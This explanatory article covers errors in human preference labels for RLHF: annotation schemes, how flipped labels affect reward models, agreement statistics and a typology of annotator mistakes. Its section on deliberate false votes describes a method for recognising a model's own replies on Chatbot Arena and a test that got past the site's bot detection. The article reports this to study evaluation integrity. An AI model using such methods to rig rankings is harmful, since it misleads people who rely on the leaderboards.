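# Errors in human preference labels and how automated checks find them

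## What is a preference label, and what does it mean for one to be wrong?

A preference label records a person's judgment of which of two responses from an AI model is better, or how good a single response is. Annotators, the people who make these judgments, may be paid workers, subject experts or ordinary users. Developers use the labels to test language models and to train them, most often through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In RLHF, developers first use the labels to train a reward model, a program that scores any response. They then train the language model to write responses that score highly.

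Some preference labels are mistakes. An annotator clicks the wrong button, overlooks a false statement, or praises one response in writing and votes for the other. Models train on these labels just as they do on correct ones, so researchers have built verifiers, which are programs, usually language models, that check labels and flag suspect ones. Whether a flag is right depends on how we define a wrong label, and there are at least three definitions.

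### What the annotator fills in

The chip company NVIDIA has published two preference datasets along with the instructions its annotators followed. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024), in *HelpSteer2-Preference*, describe the earlier one. Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *HelpSteer3-Preference*, describe its successor, which has over 40,000 comparisons. In both projects the annotator reads a prompt and two responses and rates each response separately on five-point scales for qualities such as correctness and helpfulness. Then comes the comparison, with seven options:

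| Recorded number | The annotator's choice |
|---|---|
| −3 | Response 1 much better |
| −2 | Response 1 better |
| −1 | Response 1 slightly better |
| 1 | Response 2 slightly better |
| 2 | Response 2 better |
| 3 | Response 2 much better |
| −100 | Neither response is valid |

NVIDIA left out a tie option to discourage noncommittal ratings and make annotators look harder at small differences. Annotators can choose −100 when both responses are so bad that picking a winner is pointless. In one example from the HelpSteer2 instructions, the question is what time it is in Singapore when it is 1 pm in San Francisco. One response gives 8 pm and the other 10 pm, but the right answer is 4 or 5 am the next day, depending on daylight saving time.

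The annotator also writes a short free-text justification for the choice. In HelpSteer3 it is 10–50 words long and should open with a standard sentence stating which response is better and by how much. Each record therefore holds the choice twice, as a number and in words, and the two can contradict each other. Annotators could use a search engine to check facts but could not use language models.

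Three to five people label each pair independently. NVIDIA keeps the three labels closest to each other and rounds their average to a whole number. It discards pairs whose three remaining labels span more than two points, and it excludes pairs whose average rounds to 0 from reward model training.

These rules protect well against a flipped label, which names the response the annotator did not prefer. Suppose four annotators choose 2, 2, 3 and 2, but the last label is recorded as −2. The three closest labels are 2, 2 and 3, so the flipped one is discarded. With only three annotators and labels of 2, 3 and −2, the spread is 5, so NVIDIA drops the pair. Labels of 1, 1 and −1 average to a third, which rounds to 0, so NVIDIA drops that pair too. In general, if three annotators all favour the same response, one flip can remove the pair from the dataset but cannot reverse the final label.

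In HelpSteer2, though, the spread rule removed 10% of the pairs and the zero rule removed 22% of the remainder, and neither rule distinguishes annotators' slips from honest disagreements. The rules can also miss a mistake that all three annotators make, because their matching labels pass both. A dataset with one annotator per pair has no such protection, so a flipped label goes into training.

### What one flipped label does to a reward model

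A label is a choice between two things, while a reward model has to produce a score for each. The usual bridge is the Bradley–Terry model, which the statisticians Bradley and Terry published in 1952. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (2026) places it in a line of work on paired comparisons going back to Thurstone in 1927. Each response has a hidden score r, its reward, and the chance that a person prefers A to B depends only on the difference between the two scores:

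P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B)), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The sigmoid function turns any number, here the difference between two scores, into a probability. Equal scores give 0.5, a lead of 2 gives 0.88, and a deficit of 2 gives 0.12. Adding 100 to both scores doesn't change the probability, which is one reason *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on deep learning theory, warns against reading a raw reward as an absolute measure of quality.

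Training adjusts the reward model so that the recorded choices become as probable as possible. In practice this means minimising a loss, summed over all pairs:

loss = −log sigmoid(r(chosen) − r(rejected))

"Chosen" means whichever response the label names. The difference inside the brackets is the reward margin.

Suppose A is the better response, and a partly trained reward model already scores A at 3 and B at 1. With a correct label, the margin is 2 and the loss is −log 0.881, or 0.127. If the label is flipped, B becomes the chosen response, the margin becomes −2, and the loss is −log 0.119, or 2.127. The flip raises the loss by exactly 2, which is the model's lead for A. The increase always equals the lead, so a flip raises the loss most when the model most strongly favors the better response.

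The slope of the loss determines how hard each label pulls on the scores. For a single label it equals 1 − sigmoid(margin), which gives these values:

| A's lead over B | Loss, correct label | Loss, flipped label | Pull of correct label | Pull of flipped label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 2 | 0.127 | 2.127 | 0.119 | 0.881 |
| 5 | 0.007 | 5.007 | 0.007 | 0.993 |

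At a lead of 2, one flipped label pulls about seven times as hard as one correct label, and in the opposite direction. At a lead of 5 the ratio is about 150. So a small share of flips puts a ceiling on the model's confidence. If one label in ten is flipped on pairs like this one, the pulls balance where the sigmoid equals 0.9, at a lead of about 2.2, and more training on the same mix will not widen it. The model still ranks A above B, but with less certainty than clean labels would have given it. (A real reward model fits thousands of pairs at once, so the effect of one flip also spreads to similar responses, and a one-pair sum can't give its size.)

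Using the recorded strength in training can increase the effect of a wrong label. For HelpSteer2, Wang and colleagues multiplied each pair's loss by its strength, from 1 to 3. Their reward model then scored 92.7 instead of 91.5 on RewardBench, a test made of pairs with a known better response, and NVIDIA kept the method for HelpSteer3. With this weighting, a flipped "much better" label in the example above has a loss of 6.4, three times that of a flipped "slightly better" label.

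The Bradley–Terry model cannot identify which labels are flipped, because it treats each choice as a chance event. When A's reward is 2 higher than B's, about 12% of labels should name B even if nobody makes an error. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) drew 300,000 artificial labels from the model, without any annotators, and 33.6% of them favored the response with the lower reward. A label that goes against the reward is therefore weak evidence of a mistake on its own. The model uses the same randomness to represent both misclicks and minority tastes.

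It oversimplifies people in other ways too. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists among its limits that it cannot represent ties and that it reduces every quality of a response to one number, so a safe but unhelpful answer gets a single score like any other.

### Three standards for calling a label wrong

By one standard, a label is wrong if it does not record what the annotator meant. The natural test is to ask the annotator again. *VariErr NLI* (2024) uses this test for the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another. Annotators explained their labels, and in a second round each approved or rejected their own explanations. A label on an item counts as an error only if everyone who gave it rejected their own reasons for it.

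This works only if the annotator had an intention. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) describes an annotator who rated the same exchange, a "Hello" and a stock greeting in reply, at 10, 50 and 100 on a 100-point scale on three occasions. There may be no fact about which rating is the mistake, because the annotator probably had no view of the greeting. Another annotator gave 87 and later 54 to the same neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model. That annotator more likely found the reply balanced on one day and evasive on another, so both ratings could be sincere.

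A label can also be wrong by the written guidelines or by the facts, whatever the annotator meant. How much weight this standard deserves depends on what the dataset is for. *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (2021) distinguishes prescriptive annotation, where everyone applies one view set out in the guidelines, from descriptive annotation, where annotators report their own views. HelpSteer3 is mostly prescriptive. Its annotators must put overall helpfulness first, then correctness, then clarity, and they should slightly prefer the shorter response when two seem tied. A purely descriptive project has no such rule to break, though an annotator can still get a fact wrong.

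The remaining standard is what other people would choose. A developer who wants a model that suits most users may treat the majority's choice as the right label and any other as noise. NVIDIA's averaging is close to this approach. By this standard, an honest annotator with unusual taste is wrong, which is harsh if the project was meant to learn what people want. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes preference data as judgements made under instructions, time pressure and cultural context, on which two reasonable annotators may differ.

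An example from the HelpSteer3 guidelines shows how the standards can lead to different rankings. The prompt asks who won Euro 2024, the European football championship. Response 1 correctly names Spain but gives the wrong date and city. Response 2 incorrectly names England but gives the right date and city. The guidelines rank Response 1 higher because the user mainly wanted to know who won.

An annotator might pick Response 2 because it has one error and Response 1 has two, even though the guidelines favor Response 1. That label records what the annotator meant but breaks the guidelines. If the same annotator clicked Response 1 by accident, the label would follow the guidelines but not the annotator's intention. Even when both work as designed, a verifier that compares labels with justifications would pass the first label and flag the second, while one that checks facts would do the reverse.

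The majority's choice can also conflict with the guidelines. If two responses are equally good but most readers prefer the longer one, an annotator who picks it agrees with the majority but breaks the guidelines' rule about ties.

### Agreement and Cohen's kappa

Going back to every annotator is expensive, and many prompts have no answer key. But researchers can nearly always compute inter-annotator agreement, which is how often different people give the same item the same label.

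The raw percentage flatters. Take two annotators who each choose response A half the time and who agree on 80 of 100 pairs. If both had been tossing coins they would still have agreed on about half the pairs (0.5 × 0.5 for both choosing A, plus the same for B). Cohen's kappa corrects for this. In the notation of Artstein and Poesio (2008), in *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics*, with Ao for observed agreement and Ae for the agreement expected by chance:

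kappa = (Ao − Ae) / (1 − Ae) = (0.8 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.6

The annotators' kappa was 0.6, meaning they achieved 60% of the possible agreement beyond chance. A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement, and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

The correction for chance lowers the agreement score most when one answer is much more common than the other. *BAIT* (2026) is a benchmark of passages in news articles that may trigger cognitive biases. Its two annotators agreed on whether a "bandwagon" cue was present in 45 of 50 articles, but kappa was only 0.23. One annotator had marked the cue in three articles and the other in four, so two people marking at random at those rates would have agreed 87% of the time. The effect is smaller in preference data, because neither response position wins far more often than the other. In HelpSteer2, Response 2 won 41.6% of comparisons and Response 1 won 36.5%.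 For graded labels, NVIDIA uses a weighted kappa, in which a disagreement between −3 and 3 counts far more than one between −1 and 1.

A high kappa does not show that the labels are right. Artstein and Poesio give the example of two witnesses to an event who share a prejudice and are both wrong. If every comparison has a true answer, then exactly one of the two earlier annotators with a kappa of 0.6 is right on each of the 20 pairs where they disagree. On each of the other 80, they are both right or both wrong, and we can't tell which from the agreement rate. Their average accuracy could therefore be anywhere from 10% to 90%. The 80% agreement implies that each is about 89% accurate only if they err independently and equally often, and do better than guessing.

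Annotators' errors may not be independent, because annotators read the same two responses and can be misled by the same features, such as a confident tone in a wrong answer. Two annotators who always picked the longer response would reach a kappa of 1, however often that response was worse. Ghafouri and colleagues describe a less obvious case, in which an annotator takes "helpful" to mean "informative" when the developers meant something else. That annotator will answer consistently on every retest, and annotators who share the interpretation will agree with each other.

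Low agreement is just as ambiguous. According to *Counting on Consensus* (2026), a guide to agreement measures, it can be a sign of vague instructions, poor training or a subjective task, and only the first two are faults that can be fixed.

To measure how accurate a group of annotators is, researchers need to compare its labels with something outside the group. In *Play Favorites* (2025), a study of bias in language models that act as judges, three trained annotators scored each response, and a separate, more expert team scored a random sample of 210 of them. The ordinary annotators matched the experts 91% of the time on average, and all three agreed with each other 81% of the time. The paper rightly reports the two figures separately. But the expert scores are human labels too, so the 91% measures accuracy only to the extent that the experts are right.

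## What kinds of mistake do annotators make?

An accuracy rate such as 91% measures the share of labels that are right, but not why the others are wrong. The reasons matter because different mistakes need different checks, as the Euro 2024 example showed.

Psychologists who study human error start by asking what the person meant to do. *Categorization of Action Slips* (Norman, 1981) defines a slip as an action that the person did not intend, and examines about 1,000 recorded incidents. In one example, a driver means to stop at a fish shop, follows the almost identical route home instead, and arrives without any fish. Norman left out errors in choosing the intention, which the psychologist James Reason calls mistakes. Reason's examples in *The Nature and Varieties of Human Error* include a physician who writes 5 milligrams instead of 0.5, which is a slip, and one who uses the wrong formula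 to adjust a dose, which is a mistake.

Annotators can make recording slips, such as clicking the wrong response, and misjudgements, such as voting for a response without noticing that it makes a false claim. Asking the annotator again can expose a recording slip, because they know which response they preferred, but it does little to expose a misjudgement, because they still believe the label is right.

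Some bad labels are neither slips nor mistakes. Annotators who have no opinion about the responses aren't trying to record a particular preference, so they can't fail to record it. Annotators who deliberately vote falsely also don't fail, because they get the result they wanted.

Several research groups have published lists of annotator errors, but each list includes only some of the errors. This section combines the lists in a new order that follows the annotator's work: forming a preference, judging the responses, applying the instructions, recording the choice and filling in the other fields. Deliberate false votes come last.

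### No preference, or no attention

Ghafouri and colleagues sort annotators' answers into four categories:

- **Non-attitude:** the annotator has no view but answers because the task demands it.
- **Constructed preference:** the annotator assembles a view on the spot from whatever stands out, so it may change with the context.
- **Measurement artifact:** the answer reflects a failure of the process, such as a confusing task.
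- **Genuine preference:** the answer reflects the annotator's values or tastes, and tends to survive a change of day or wording.

They applied the scheme to PRISM, a dataset in which people rate chatbot replies on a 100-point scale. In 44 cases, the same person had rated an identical exchange more than once, with scores at least 15 points apart. The researchers classed 25 of these (57%) as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, four as measurement artifacts and one as a genuine preference that had not yet settled. The greeting rated 10, 50 and 100 was a non-attitude, and the reply about Kanye West was a constructed preference. In one of the artifacts, the chatbot had just repeated the user's prompt. The annotator rated this reply 1 on one occasion and 47 on another, probably without reading it the second time.

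The 57% is a share of conflicting ratings, so it does not mean that most labels are non-attitudes. It also depends on how the researchers separated the first two categories. They count conflicting ratings as non-attitudes when the content, such as a greeting, gives no reason to prefer anything. Their finding that all the conflicts on generic content were non-attitudes therefore follows largely from this definition.

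A constructed preference is harder to call a mistake, because it may be exactly what the annotator thought at the time. But it can depend on details that a model shouldn't learn from. In PluriHarms, a dataset of harm ratings, one annotator gave 100 to a request for instructions on overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls and 0 to a reworded version of the same request. Of 281 pairs of ratings on prompts with equivalent meanings, 16.7% differed by more than 30 points.

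Carelessness could explain some of these conflicts. But Ghafouri and colleagues report that the conflicts persist among annotators who pass attention checks, which makes carelessness a less likely explanation for the whole pattern. The checks don't rule it out, because an annotator can pass one and stop reading later.

Carelessness is a bigger worry where nobody pays or trains the annotators. Chatbot Arena is a public website where visitors enter a prompt, read replies from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The site ranks the models by fitting the Bradley–Terry model to the votes. *Challenges in Trustworthy Human Evaluation of Chatbots* (Zhao, Rush and Goyal, 2024) describes three sources of poor votes on such sites. Apathetic visitors come for free access to the models and vote at random. Adversarial visitors try to raise a particular model's rank. Sincere visitors vote arbitrarily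 when their question gives them no clear basis for a choice.

To measure the effect of apathy, Zhao, Rush and Goyal took 55,000 real votes on 64 models, treated the resulting ranking as correct, and replaced some of the votes with random ones. They tracked three models that together appeared in less than 10% of the votes, so their ranks were easier to disturb than those of more common models. With 10% random votes, Llama-2-13b-chat rose from 39th to 34th and Mistral-7b-instruct fell from 36th to 41st, while Llama-2-7b-chat stayed at 21st. Even 1% moved Mistral two places, which suggests that its score was very close to its neighbours'. The experiment did not measure how many real votes are apathetic, and the researchers knew of no study that had.

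In a test of arbitrary votes, four computer science undergraduates who cared about the work and had unlimited time judged answers to open-ended questions, such as how to improve the education system. They rated qualities such as reasoning and writing style separately, which should be easier than choosing an overall winner. Their agreement was still poor. Fleiss' kappa, which extends the chance correction in Cohen's kappa to more than two raters, ranged from about −0.12 to 0.27.

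Zhao, Rush and Goyal argue that arbitrary votes are useful because they show that the models perform about equally well on such questions. This seems right, so arbitrary votes don't belong on a list of mistakes. But a single arbitrary vote looks just like an apathetic one. Zhao et al. suggest checking users instead of votes, because sincere users may disagree about individual pairs but should rank the models more similarly overall. A user whose ranking resembles nobody else's may be voting apathetically. This check needs many votes from each user.

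### Misjudging the responses

An attentive annotator can still pick the worse response, most obviously by missing a factual error. *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) reports two early experiments on this, using models of the time on news summaries, product descriptions and how-to answers.

In the first experiment, Hosking and colleagues had one group of paid online workers mark 900 outputs for ten kinds of error, such as factual errors, repetition and refusing a reasonable request. A different group scored the same outputs from 1 to 5 by whatever criteria they thought important. The researchers then used a regression to estimate how much each kind of error lowered the score. Refusals lowered it most, while factual errors and misstatements of the user's request had much smaller effects.

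This result may mean that people care little about factual errors, or that they don't notice them. The regression can't separate these explanations, because it relied on errors that other workers had noticed.

The second experiment helps. Hidden instructions told the models to write cautiously, authoritatively, simply or in complex language, and a fifth set of outputs had no such instruction. Workers again marked the errors, and the researchers carefully checked 300 of the outputs themselves as a stand-in for experts. Leaving out refusals, these were the shares of outputs with a factual error:

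| Tone of the output | According to workers | According to the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| No instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Cautious and uncertain | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| Authoritative and persuasive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

Even if every error the workers marked was real, they caught only about a fifth of the errors in ordinary outputs and a tenth in authoritative ones. They caught up to 57% of the errors in cautious outputs. So a confident tone seems to make errors harder to notice, and training on such judgments may accidentally reward confidence.

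The size of these differences is less certain than their direction. Each of the researchers' figures is based on about 60 outputs, and the researchers knew what they were testing. The workers' figures use the most common answer for each output, so an error that only one worker noticed would usually not count. Time pressure probably contributed too. The instructions asked workers to check facts on Wikipedia or Google, but they were paid £0.60 per pair of outputs and the median worker earned more than £13 an hour, so that worker must have spent less than three minutes checking two outputs for seven kinds of error.

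Later researchers planted the errors themselves, so they knew which answer was right. Findeis, Weers and colleagues (2025), in *Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?*, had a language model write two similar answers to each of 100 factual questions. They then changed one to three names, numbers or dates in one answer. Three annotators compared each pair. They called 18% of the pairs ties and chose the unaltered answer in 76.8% of the rest, which works out to about 63% correct choices and 19% wrong ones overall.

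Suppose that annotators who notice a planted error always vote against it, and that those who miss it but still choose are guessing. If q is the share of choices in which they noticed the error, then the share of choices against it is q + (1 − q)/2. Setting this equal to 0.768 gives a q of about 0.54. On these assumptions, annotators noticed the error in only about half the cases where they made a choice.

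Other figures are consistent with this, though they measure different things. In *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), a project to build reward models, people working without language-model tools matched the reference labels on 81% of the pairs with uncontroversial answers. The match rose to 93% when people guided language models that could also draw on similar labelled examples. *AI Hallucination from Students' Perspective* (2026) cites a finding that medical trainees were only 55% accurate at detecting AI-generated falsehoods, and 44.2% on complex clinical material.

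Reason's chapter lists conditions under which inspectors miss defects, and several apply to annotators. Inspectors miss more defects when they are tired or hurried, when they don't expect a problem in that place, or when they have just found another defect nearby. An annotator who spots a wrong date may therefore miss a wrong name in the next sentence.

All these misjudgements depend on the responses, but they might also depend on the annotator's condition. In *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) define a rater state shift as a systematic, sustained change in an annotator's state, such as their mood or attention, under the conditions of the work. They call the shift a rater state confound if it affects the recorded preference, and correlated rater state bias if it affects many annotators in the same way. They suspect, for instance, that people who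 spend hours reading about abuse or suicide come to prefer replies that offer immediate emotional validation.

Their model shows why averaging wouldn't remove such a bias. Let p be the usual probability of choosing the comforting reply, f the share of labels that people give in the altered state, and δ the change in probability that the state causes. Then:

observed probability = p + f × δ

With p = 0.5, f = 0.2 and δ = 0.15, the observed probability is 0.53. Collecting more labels under the same conditions makes this estimate more precise but doesn't bring it back to 0.5. A reward model that fits this figure scores the comforting reply about 0.12 higher. That difference is tiny for one pair, but it could matter if it recurs across a whole class of prompts.

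Shared working conditions also make a large workforce less informative than it looks. If annotators work in teams of 200 and the correlation within a team is 0.1, the equivalent number of independent annotators is the actual number divided by 1 + 199 × 0.1 = 20.9. A thousand annotators then provide about as much information as 48 independent ones.

All of these values are illustrative. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk present the idea as a hypothesis and have no direct evidence that it happens in preference annotation. Their evidence of strain comes mainly from content moderation, where workers review violent and abusive material. If the hypothesis is right, preferences should drift during a session and shift most on distressing topics, and annotators who share conditions should drift together. It would count against the hypothesis if preferences were stable after allowing for changes in topics,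 models and guidelines.

### Misapplied instructions

An annotator can read both responses correctly and still make a choice that goes against the guidelines. James Reason's account of rule-based mistakes fits this case well. It describes people misapplying a good rule, applying a bad one, or failing to apply a good one.

NVIDIA's HelpSteer3 guidelines, under which the shorter response wins a tie, can illustrate all three kinds of mistake. Annotators misapply this good rule if they pick the shorter response even though the longer one is clearly more helpful. Always picking the response with fewer errors is applying a bad rule, as in the Euro 2024 example. An annotator who forgets the tie rule and picks the longer of two equally good responses fails to apply a good rule.

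Annotators also struggle to judge qualities separately, even when told to. Hosking and colleagues told workers that an accurate but irrelevant response should still pass on factual accuracy, then included some responses that a model had written for a different prompt. The workers rated these lower than the other response in the pair more than 97% of the time, so they were paying attention. But they also marked the misplaced responses as less factually accurate and more self-contradictory, although neither quality depends on the prompt. Hosking and colleagues suspect that workers form an overall impression first and let it influence their other ratings. If so, annotators sometimes give a response a low accuracy rating only because they disliked it.

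Sometimes the problem is the instructions. For example, some annotators take "helpful" to mean informative, while others take it to mean emotionally supportive or practical. Repeated items won't reveal this, so Ghafouri and colleagues recommend interviewing annotators about how they read the criteria, or testing statistically whether an item works differently for different groups. If the meanings differ, the developer should rewrite the question, because each annotator correctly answered the question as they understood it.

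### Recording slips

Here the annotator judges the responses as intended but then clicks the wrong option or presses the wrong key. Three of Norman's categories suggest how this could happen.

A mode error occurs when someone misreads the situation and does what would have been right in a different one. Norman's example is a text editor in which typing "edit" in the wrong mode destroys the whole manuscript. An annotator could make a similar error by assuming that the response they prefer is still on the left after the tool has shuffled the responses.

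In a capture error, a more familiar sequence of actions replaces the intended one, as when someone who meant to stop for fish drives straight home. An annotator who has chosen Response 2 for ten pairs in a row might choose it again by habit when they meant to choose Response 1. A description error comes from an intention that is too vague. An annotator who thinks only "the one with the list" may click the wrong response when both contain lists.

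In *Design rules based on analyses of human error*, Norman argued that many features of computer systems encourage slips and that better design can reduce them. For preference labels, a tool could show the chosen text again before the annotator submits it. People catch many of their slips as they make them, but relying on this would be risky because *Aligning to Illusions* (2026) found that annotators failed to notice when experimenters had swapped their preferences.

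A slip is hard to spot from the label alone, but much easier to spot if the annotator has also written down a reason.

### Labels that contradict each other

Airbnb's customer support system collects several labels and a written reason for each case. *Agent-in-the-Loop* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial in which 40 human support agents labelled more than 5,000 cases while serving customers in the United States. Each agent labelled about 11 cases a day on top of their normal work. They answered customers through a messaging service that allowed hours for a reply, and they stayed about as productive as colleagues who did no labelling.

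When a customer writes in, the system looks up relevant documents, such as policies and guides, and a language model drafts two replies. The agent then does four things:

1. Choose the better draft and say whether it is slightly better, better or significantly better.
2. Decide whether to use a draft, and explain why in free text.
3. Mark how relevant each of the retrieved documents is.
4. Add any information that was needed but missing.

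Each step took a median of one to two minutes. Human reviewers and a language-model verifier later checked the labels against the conversation for four types of error.

In a **preference mismatch**, an agent says they prefer one draft but selects the other. For example, an agent might write that draft A explains the refund more clearly and then choose draft B.

In an **adoption mismatch**, the agent rejects a draft because of its formatting, such as a bulleted list, then uses the same formatting in the reply to the customer.

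**Incorrect knowledge annotation.** The agent relies on a policy but marks the document that contains it as irrelevant. In Airbnb's example, the agent advises a customer about cancelling but labels the relevant policy documents irrelevant.

**Omitted missing knowledge** occurs when the agent gives the customer an essential detail, such as the amount of a refund, but does not record that the system lacked it.

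Of the four mistakes, only a preference mismatch involves the preference label itself. The other three affect the accompanying labels, which Airbnb also uses for training. When an agent marks a document as irrelevant, that document becomes a negative example for the model that finds documents. A wrong mark therefore trains the model to skip a policy that the agent has just used.

A contradiction also doesn't show which side is wrong. In a preference mismatch, the agent may have clicked the wrong draft, typed "A" when they meant "B", or changed their mind after writing. The label is flipped only in the first case. Likewise, an agent who objects to bullet points and then uses them may have given a poor reason for a sound decision.

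Airbnb has evidence about the cause of omitted knowledge. In about 2,000 further cases, it compared labels that agents gave during the conversation with labels they gave afterwards. The reviewers agreed with 76.5% of the immediate labels on missing knowledge and 63.9% of the delayed ones. Delay made almost no difference to the other three steps. This pattern looks like a memory lapse, which Reason groups with slips. The agent knows the refund amount while writing the reply, but later forgets that it did not come from the system.

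Such errors are unusually easy to detect in the Airbnb setting because the agents who judge the drafts also reply to the customer, so their labels can be compared with their actions. A paid annotator who only rates responses leaves no record of actions, so an adoption mismatch could not be detected.

### Deliberate false votes

Zhao, Rush and Goyal describe adversarial voters, who want the wrong result. For example, a developer might try to raise its own model's position on Chatbot Arena. The site hides the models' names until after the vote, so the developer first has to recognise its own model's reply.

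Zhao, Rush and Goyal built a simple method for recognising replies from an attacker's own model. A language model generates text piece by piece and gives each possible next piece a probability. The attacker takes a reply from the site and calculates what share of its pieces were among the likely options under the attacker's model. If the share is high enough, the attacker concludes that the model wrote the reply and votes for it. In tests on three models, the method recognised 91–100% of the model's own replies and wrongly attributed 10–13% of other models' replies to it.

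Zhao, Rush and Goyal then simulated the attack on the same 55,000 votes. When 10% of votes were adversarial, Llama-2-7b-chat rose from 21st to 17th and Mistral-7b-instruct from 36th to 29th. Random votes had lowered Mistral-7b-instruct's rank and left Llama-2-7b-chat's unchanged. An attacker needs a lot of votes to reach 10%, but they note that the site shows new models more often, which would help the attacker.

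In October 2024 they also tested the live site's defences. Their program got past the site's bot detection, submitting 100 prompts and voting on the replies. It voted only for ties, to avoid affecting the rankings.

Chatbot Arena compares each user's votes with past voting patterns to find anomalies. Attackers can respond by changing their internet addresses or by asking open-ended questions, on which sincere users disagree anyway. They can also write a plausible justification for each vote, so comparing the two would reveal nothing.

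### What each type leaves in the data

The table lists the types of mistake. It also includes constructed preferences, which may be sincere but produce similar inconsistencies. Some traces of these appear only if the developer has planned for them, for instance by repeating items or asking annotators for written reasons.

| Type | Example | Trace in the data | Check that could see it |
|---|---|---|---|
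| No preference | The same greeting gets 10, 50 and 100 | Answers change when an item repeats | Repeated items |
| No attention | A visitor votes without reading | Votes have no relation to the content | Attention checks; comparison of the user's overall ranking of models with other users' |
| Constructed preference | The same request gets 100 in one wording and 0 in another | Answers change with wording or context | Reworded or reordered items |
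| Misjudgement | The annotator misses a wrong date and prefers that response | Label and justification agree, but the chosen response contains a false claim | Web search, running code or expert review |
| Shifted state (hypothesis) | A distressed annotator starts to favour comforting replies | Preferences drift during a session or after upsetting topics | Comparison of labels over time and by topic |
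| Misapplied instructions | The annotator picks the longer of two tied responses | A steady pattern, or a justification that uses the wrong criterion | Comparison of justifications with the guidelines; interviews |
| Recording slip | The annotator prefers A but clicks B | An isolated label that contradicts the justification | Comparison of label and justification; asking the annotator again |
| Contradictory or missing accompanying label | A support agent uses a policy but marks it irrelevant | A field conflicts with the reply to the customer, or is empty | Comparison of each field with the conversation |
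| Deliberate false vote | A developer votes for its own model | Unusually steady support for one model | Bot detection; comparison with other users' voting patterns |

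## How many wrong-looking labels are mistakes, and how many are real disagreements?

Suppose 100 annotators each compare responses A and B once, and 70 choose A. The other 30 may prefer B, or all 100 may prefer A, with 30 choosing B by mistake. The votes are the same either way, so no analysis of them can show which is true. But the developer needs to know, because the 30 votes for B are worth keeping if they reflect real preferences and need correcting if they are mistakes.

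Asking the same people again separates the two explanations. Members of the divided group will nearly always repeat their answers. In the careless group, if slips happen at random, each person has a 0.7² + 0.3² = 0.58 chance of giving the same answer twice.

### What repeated questions reveal

Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, prove that this problem is general. With one anonymous forced choice per person, even an unlimited number of votes reveals only the overall lean towards A or B. Repeated answers also reveal how much of the disagreement lasts:

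disagreement between different people − disagreement of people with themselves = τ / 2

If a choice of A counts as +1 and a choice of B as −1, each person has an average over many repeats, and τ is the variance of these averages across people. In the divided group, 70% of people average +1 and 30% average −1, so τ is 1 − 0.4² = 0.84. In the careless group, everyone averages 0.4, so τ is 0. The table adds a mixed group with the same 70 to 30 split.

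| Group | Two people disagree | One person disagrees with themselves | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Divided: 70% prefer A, 30% prefer B, no slips | 42% | 0% | 42 points |
| Mixed: 80% prefer A, 20% prefer B, one answer in six is a slip | 42% | 28% | 14 points |
| Careless: all prefer A, 30% of answers are slips | 42% | 42% | 0 points |

Repeats can't distinguish slips from a lack of preference, though. Suppose that each time they are asked, annotators have a 40% chance of seeing a reason to prefer A, and otherwise pick at random because they have to choose. A then gets 70% of the votes and annotators repeat their earlier choice 58% of the time, the same rates as in the careless group. A "no preference" option would expose the difference, because these annotators would use it 60% of the time. NVIDIA's decision to leave out ties hides this kind of indifference.

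The formula also counts repeated mistakes as lasting disagreement. It can't distinguish an annotator who misses the same false claim twice, or misreads the guidelines the same way every time, from one with unusual taste. Annotators who remember their first answer may also repeat it, which makes accidental errors look like stable preferences. Saravanan and colleagues tested their results only on artificial data.

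Their simulations used 512 single votes and up to 64 repeated answers per comparison, far more than the three to five labels that NVIDIA collects. But a developer who wants only the average for a dataset can pool a few repeats from each of many comparisons. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend repeating 5–8% of each annotator's items, with at least 20 other items between an item and its repeat. In their example, the repeats add $250 to the cost of a $5,000 project.

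*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) included a small test of how often people repeat their own judgments. Participants compared two chatbot answers to questions they had asked in the past, one written with access to personal information about them and one without. Three days later, ten of them judged 75 of the same pairs again without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same response in 68.0% of cases. The rate was 73.9% where they had first called one response much better and 58.6% where they had called it slightly better.

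If people have a fixed preference and stray from it independently each time, a 68% match means they stray in 20% of their answers. But not all of that is error. Some participants may have changed their minds or never had much of a preference, and a move from "slightly better" to "about the same" would also count as a mismatch. Ten people are too few for a general estimate, and since nobody else judged the same pairs, the experiment can't show how much disagreement between people would last.

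*How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?* (2026) points out that repeated comparisons also carry information about how strongly people feel. Suppose A's reward is 1 higher than B's for 70% of users, and B's is 5 higher than A's for the other 30%. Under the Bradley–Terry model, A wins about 51% of single comparisons, yet the average reward favours B by 0.8. A developer who treats the minority votes as noise loses that strong preference along with any mistakes.

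### What the published rates measure

Widely used preference datasets rarely contain repeat labels, so most published figures are based on weaker evidence. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) and *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (2024) collect agreement rates from early projects. *TaP* (2025) and *Reward-Robust RLHF in LLMs* (2024) report their own tests. The table compares these rates.

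| Agreement | Who agreed with whom, and on what | Reported in |
|---|---|---|
| 38% or 46%, depending on the task | Paid labellers with researchers, choosing among four options | *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* |
| About 60% | Researchers with each other, choosing among four options | *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* |
| 77% | Labellers with researchers, in a later project with closer supervision | *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* |
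| 73% | Annotators with each other, on general instructions | *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* |
| Nearly 80% | Annotators with each other, on 300 pairs | *TaP* |
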